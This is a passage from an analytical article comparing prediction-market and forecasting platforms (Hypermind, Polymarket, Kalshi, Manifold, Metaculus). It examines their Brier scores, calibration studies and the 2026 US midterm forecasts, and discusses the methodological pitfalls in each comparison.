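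This is the best evidence that real money improves accuracy, because the real-money and play-money contracts covered the same events on the same website. But traders could choose which contracts to trade, so the better-informed ones may have gone to the real-money versions. Many of the trades also concerned the same events, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of trades. If the advantage is real, it didn't require large stakes. Accounts with five or ten dollars were common, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Kalshi's billion-dollar rise shows what iPredict couldn't achieve in NZ*.

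Evidence from elections is mixed on whether larger stakes would make prices more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were less accurate than its other election markets, and attributes this to low trading volume, which left little money to win. Those markets also ran for only six days. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that PredictIt called more outcomes correctly in the 2024 elections than Kalshi or Polymarket, even though it capped each trader's position and handled far less money. That measure ignores how far prices were from 50%, so it is a poor test of probabilities.

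Play money also did well in the 2022 US midterms, when Manifold scored better than both Polymarket and PredictIt. But *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, which made the comparison, estimated very roughly that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to establish a significant difference.

### Hypermind

Servan-Schreiber returned to the question in July 2026 with a much longer record. In 2014 he launched Hypermind, a play-money market mostly about politics and economics. Its traders all start with the same amount and get no refills, so bad forecasters lose their influence. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their play-money profits. Prizes for the 1,141 markets he analyzed totaled €72,000, or about €63 per market.

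Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports Brier scores of 0.119 for Hypermind, 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. All three scores use the price halfway through each market's life. The scores for the other two platforms come from Brier.fyi, an independent site, and cover 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts on other platforms. Those counterparts weren't on Hypermind, so the three scores don't cover the same questions.

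He matched the platforms by topic instead. Elections and geopolitics make up 70% of Hypermind's markets and economics 21%. Hypermind has very few sports markets, where the other two platforms had some of their worst scores. Reweighting their scores to Hypermind's mix of topics gives 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. Much of Kalshi's improvement comes from economics, where its score of 0.073 is based on only about 13 markets.

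Questions matched by topic also differ in difficulty. Hypermind's score of 0.119 counts each candidate in a larger field as a separate yes-or-no question. A forecaster who knew nothing would score 0.139 by giving each of six candidates a one-in-six chance, but 0.25 by giving each of two candidates a 50% chance. The scores therefore depend partly on how many candidates the markets list. Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three platforms are "in the same ballpark", which is about as much as the scores can support.

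The calibration comparison used far more of the other platforms' data. The average gap between price and outcome rate was 1.8 percentage points on Hypermind, 2.0 on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi. Contracts priced between 45 and 50 cents make up 88% of Kalshi's 347,373 markets, and without them its gap falls to 0.7 points. Servan-Schreiber argues that Hypermind's gap is no larger than chance would produce with its 3,371 contracts. That is a good reason not to rank Kalshi above Hypermind, but Hypermind could still have a small bias that it has too few contracts to reveal.

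Servan-Schreiber has a business interest in the result, and says he has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years. He publishes Hypermind's prices and outcomes, so others can check the calculations, but his choice of examples calls for more caution. He also reports that Hypermind beat the real-money markets PredictIt and Betfair, by 16% and 17% on average, on four political events of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Those comparisons used the same events, but he chose events that had shocked people. When the outcome is a surprise, the market that gave the favorite a lower probability gets the better score, even if pricing favorites that way would have made it less accurate on ordinary events.

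### When neither side stakes cash

Platforms can differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to money. An employee of Metaculus compared it with Manifold on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time that each question was open on both platforms, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus scored better on 48 of the questions, and the difference was highly significant.

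The sample wasn't random, because the bot's operator had picked questions to his own taste, many of them about the war in Ukraine. All the questions had been written for Metaculus users, and far more people forecast them there than on Manifold. Neither platform's users bet cash, although Manifold users could at one time turn their play money into charitable donations, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) finds that they responded to this incentive.

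The gap of 0.023 is about four times the largest gap that the football comparison was likely to miss. If two platforms without cash stakes can differ that much, a similar gap between a real-money site and a play-money site needn't come from the money. The same problem affects a larger 2025 comparison in *Calibration City*, for which wasabipesto, the developer of Brier.fyi, had grouped 931 markets from different platforms by question. Kalshi led by only a few percent, Metaculus was best on science, and Manifold ranked low. Manifold's low rank could equally be due to its play money or to having fewer traders on each question.

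## What do the records of Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket show?

Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket each publish a record of their own accuracy. They differ in what they score and when, so similar numbers can mean different things.

Metaculus has no prices. Its users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its track record and the 64-question comparison with Manifold are both based on this combined forecast. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 80% and 90%. With equal weights, the median is 30%. If the same five traded with equal budgets in Manski's model, the price would be 40 cents, because two of the five, or 40%, think the chance is above 40%. Giving the person at 90% a larger budget would raise the price but not change the median. A good record on Metaculus is therefore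 evidence for its way of combining opinions, not for trading.

Manifold's *Calibration* page is based on trades. Every hour, Manifold samples 2% of all past trades on resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders, which comes to about 90,000 trades. A trade that moves the price from 40% to 60% counts as a forecast of 50%. It then groups trades with similar probabilities and plots how often their questions resolved Yes. In January 2026, the page showed an overall Brier score of 0.174.

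Under this method, a question with 1,000 trades counts 50 times as much as one with 20, and a price that stays unchanged for a month hardly counts. Manifold points out that traders usually correct large mistakes at once, so the price on a typical day may be better than the score suggests. But the minimum of 15 traders leaves out the site's many small markets, where there is less reason to trust the price.

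Critics used to complain that Manifold's prices were biased towards Yes, meaning that events happened less often than the prices implied. On the page's chart, this bias would put most dots below the diagonal. The Brier score can't show it, because prices five points too high add as much to the score as prices five points too low.

Polymarket's accuracy page uses the price at five moments before each market resolves. It includes a calibration chart and a Brier score, which was 0.0627 in August 2026, but its most prominent figure is a percentage called "accuracy".

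| Time before resolution | Accuracy, February 2026 | Accuracy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| 1 week | 88.8% | 94.1% |
| 1 day | 88.2% | 96.3% |
| 12 hours | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| 4 hours | 95.4% | 98.6% |

### Why accuracy isn't calibration

Polymarket's accuracy figure is the share of markets in which the side priced above 50 cents won. If 100 events are priced at 60 cents and all of them happen, accuracy is 100%, even though the prices were 40 cents too low. If only 60 happen, the prices were calibrated, but accuracy is 60%. When prices are calibrated, accuracy should equal the average price of the favored side, so a high figure mainly shows that most prices were far from 50 cents.

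A market can easily produce such prices with little information. Suppose an election has 20 candidates about whom nobody knows anything. A market that prices each of them at 5 cents favors No on all 20 contracts and is right about 19, for an accuracy of 95% and a Brier score of 0.0475. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) praises Polymarket for a worse score, 0.0581 on prices 12 hours before resolution, and quotes a rule of thumb that a score below 0.1 is "great".

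Polymarket's real questions also lean heavily toward No, which is how 73.8% of its markets have resolved. Someone who always gave Yes a 26.2% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.193. Polymarket's 0.0627 is much better, so its prices contain a lot of information. But some of that information arrives very late. An election decided at midnight may not formally resolve until the next day, so the price four hours before resolution would reflect a known result. Other questions gradually become easier to answer as their deadlines approach. One example in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* is "US bank failure by January 31?", which takes little skill to answer on January 30.

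The mix of questions strongly affects the February figures. Accuracy was higher a month before resolution than a day before, though traders surely don't know less as an event approaches. The likely reason is that only markets open for at least a month have a price from a month before resolution. Those markets include many on candidates with almost no chance, while football games and short-term bets on cryptocurrency count only in the figures closer to resolution. By August, the one-day figure had risen by eight points. Traders are unlikely to have improved that much in six months, so the mix of markets, or Polymarket's way of selecting them, probably changed.

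The accuracy figures became widely known through a dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough. According to *Polymarket Is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025), he removed extreme probabilities, which helps exclude questions that were nearly settled, and still found 90% accuracy a month ahead and 94% four hours ahead. He also found that Polymarket tended to overestimate how likely events were, as Manifold did.

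The figure is much lower for a harder set of questions. The political scientists Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their finding that 67% of Polymarket's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 93% on PredictIt. They also found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, so at most one of those prices could be the right probability.

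### Can one compare the platforms' scores?

The gap between Manifold's score of 0.174 and Polymarket's better score of 0.0627 is almost no evidence of which platform forecasts better, because the scores differ in the questions they cover, when they take the price, and whether busy markets count more than quiet ones. Polymarket's own score varies by more than that gap when the questions and the moment of scoring change. It was 0.025 in *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers 7,661 markets, and 0.165 in the comparison that Servan-Schreiber used, which took the price halfway through each market's life.

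Calibration curves are less sensitive to the difficulty of the questions, but grouping contracts by price can distort them. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis objected that it had compared the outcome rate in each price group with the group's midpoint. Suppose a group runs from 0% to 10% and most of its contracts are at 1%. In a perfectly calibrated market, slightly more than 1% of these events would happen, but the analysis would compare that rate with 5%, making longshots look overpriced. Comparing the outcome rate with the group's average price avoids the problem.

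The cleanest way to compare two platforms is to score both on the same questions at the same times. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "Superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in its forecasting tournaments), did this for interest-rate decisions at four central banks. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports an average daily score of 0.135 for the Superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket (lower is better), with the Superforecasters ahead on 76% of days. The company has an obvious interest in that result. Its 1,756 daily forecasts also cover far fewer meetings, so a few surprising decisions could account for much of the gap.

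### A million forecasts

The broadest outside check is the study by Dickerson and colleagues that Decker objected to. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, over ten years and twelve subjects. According to its abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the forecasts were well calibrated overall.

The prices were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate after that, mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Of the Brier score's three parts, resolution improved, while reliability was good from the start.

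The platforms were well calibrated overall, but not in every subject. They overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those in elections. Such errors can cancel out when the subjects are pooled. If 20% of conflict events priced at 30 cents happen, and 40% of election events at that price do, then with equal numbers of each, 30% of the pooled events happen. That matches the price exactly, although each group is off by ten points.

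The researchers' preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious. It drops this claim and adds that the biases occur in "highly consequential areas" and that the platforms don't provide certainty about single events. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a calibrated 30% forecast is useful but still leaves the event quite uncertain.

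### How far prices are from the right probability

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration separately by subject and time to resolution, using 58.7 million trades on Kalshi and 135.6 million on Polymarket at prices between 5 and 95 cents. For each combination, he estimated two numbers, a and b, in the equation

odds of the event = eᵃ × (odds implied by the price)ᵇ

where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If prices are calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. The number a captures a general lean towards Yes or No. The number b is the recalibration slope. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, so that favorites are underpriced and longshots overpriced. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

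For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before closing, the slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If a is zero, the event's actual odds are 2.33 to the power of 1.83, or about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%. By the same calculation, a 10-cent contract has a chance of just under 2%. Le also fitted a curve that doesn't assume this equation, and political prices were still poorly calibrated, with events priced at 75 cents happening 88.6% of the time.

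| Slope on Kalshi | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

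Prices further from resolution were generally more compressed toward 50%, as Page and Clemen had found on Intrade. Sports prices were nearly calibrated in the last week but far too close to 50% more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last day, which matches the overpriced favorites that Qiu and Qiu found in Polymarket's temperature markets. Le suggests, without data to test either idea, that weather traders overreact to forecasts and that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near 50%.

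Political prices on Kalshi were off by 11.7 percentage points on average, against 0.7 to 2.2 points in the other five subjects. Yet politics had the best Brier score of the six, at 0.119, while sports had the worst, at 0.185. The political prices separated winners from losers well enough to make up for their poor calibration. They are therefore more useful than the sports prices for predicting who will win, but less reliable as exact probabilities.

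The political figures are less certain than the number of trades suggests. Le weights each trade by its number of contracts, and the largest 0.15% of trades make up about 15% of Kalshi's volume. Counting every trade equally lowers the political slope by 0.33 on average. The trades also concern only about 850 political events, and many of those were decided together. In November 2024, for example, contracts on the presidency and on individual states largely won or lost as a group, so wins by the favorites on a single night could raise the slope substantially. When Le allowed for such links, his standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in slopes turned out to be noise.

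Political prices still stood out after that correction, and the slope was also above 1 for contracts on governors and on New York's mayor. On Polymarket, the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and crypto. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because traders on the two exchanges were largely betting on the same elections.

### Do the studies disagree?

A Princeton senior thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), found a much smaller error on Polymarket. It took one price a day from 188,509 resolved markets between November 2022 and December 2025 and estimated an overall slope of 1.112. With no lean towards Yes or No, that slope implies a probability of 72% at a price of 70 cents and 8% at 10 cents. These two-point errors are consistent with the good calibration that Dickerson and colleagues reported, though a buyer at 10 cents would lose a fifth of his money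 on average. The two studies describe much the same prices and differ mostly in which errors they count as small.

Like Le's work, the thesis finds that compression gets worse further from resolution and that prices are most informative in politics. It measures informativeness with a skill score, the fraction by which market prices reduce the Brier score compared with always forecasting the average outcome rate. The score was 0.565 in politics, 0.264 in sports and 0.398 overall. Polymarket's own page implies a skill score of about 0.68, since its Brier score of 0.0627 is 68% below the baseline of 0.193. Most of the difference is probably because the thesis includes prices from every day of a market's life, often long before the outcome.

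The findings on sports are harder to reconcile. The thesis found the usual bias in every subject, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no clear losses on sports longshots. Sampling may explain the difference. The thesis used one price per day, so a contract on next year's champion counts hundreds of times and a contract on tonight's game only once or twice. Among sports contracts, Le found compressed prices in the long-dated ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted by contract or by dollar, which gives long-lived contracts no extra influence.

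Weighting alone may not explain why the results on elections differ. Dickerson and colleagues found that the platforms underestimated the chances of election events. The compression towards 50 cents that Le found would usually have the opposite effect, because most political contracts are longshots (only 31% of those on Polymarket resolved Yes) and compression makes longshots too expensive. The two studies must therefore be measuring different errors. Le's "politics" category also includes government policy and covers only two of the four platforms, so both findings could be right. But for an election price below 50 cents, Dickerson and colleagues' result implies an upward correction and Le's implies a downward one.

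### The 2026 midterms

Small comparisons between prediction markets and forecasts that don't come from betting, on the same races in the US midterm elections of November 2026, gave mixed results. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the Superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 Senate races, based on forecasts from the day before the vote. These scores assume that the Democrat would win in Alaska, which was still undecided. If she lost, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.

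More than a third of the gap between 0.086 and 0.101 comes from Iowa, where the Superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. The Superforecasters were also more confident about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. If the polls underestimated one party in several states at once, forecasters who leaned towards that party would score better in all of them, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, McClure (2026) was surprised to find that Polymarket did better in the House than the statistician Nate Silver's model. He warned against drawing a general conclusion from one contest.

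The New York Times compared the markets with other forecasts over the course of the campaign. For most of the race, the markets did no better than election forecasts based on polls and other indicators, according to the newspaper, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better than those forecasts as Election Day approached and the polls and forecasts became stale.

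The New York Times found that FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, was the most accurate forecaster over the whole campaign. The site's founder describes the analysis in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026). The Times calculated Brier scores for individual races and charted them from 90 days before the election to Election Day. Morris acknowledges that the markets beat his site on individual races in the final days. He argues that his site would have looked even better if the Times had scored control of the House and Senate, but those are only two outcomes, and he has a financial interest because he sells the forecasts.

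For most of the campaign, the markets added no measurable accuracy to the polling models, which gives some support to Marshall's complaint about Wisconsin that market prices merely follow the polls. But if prices had only copied the polls, they would have become outdated when the polls did.
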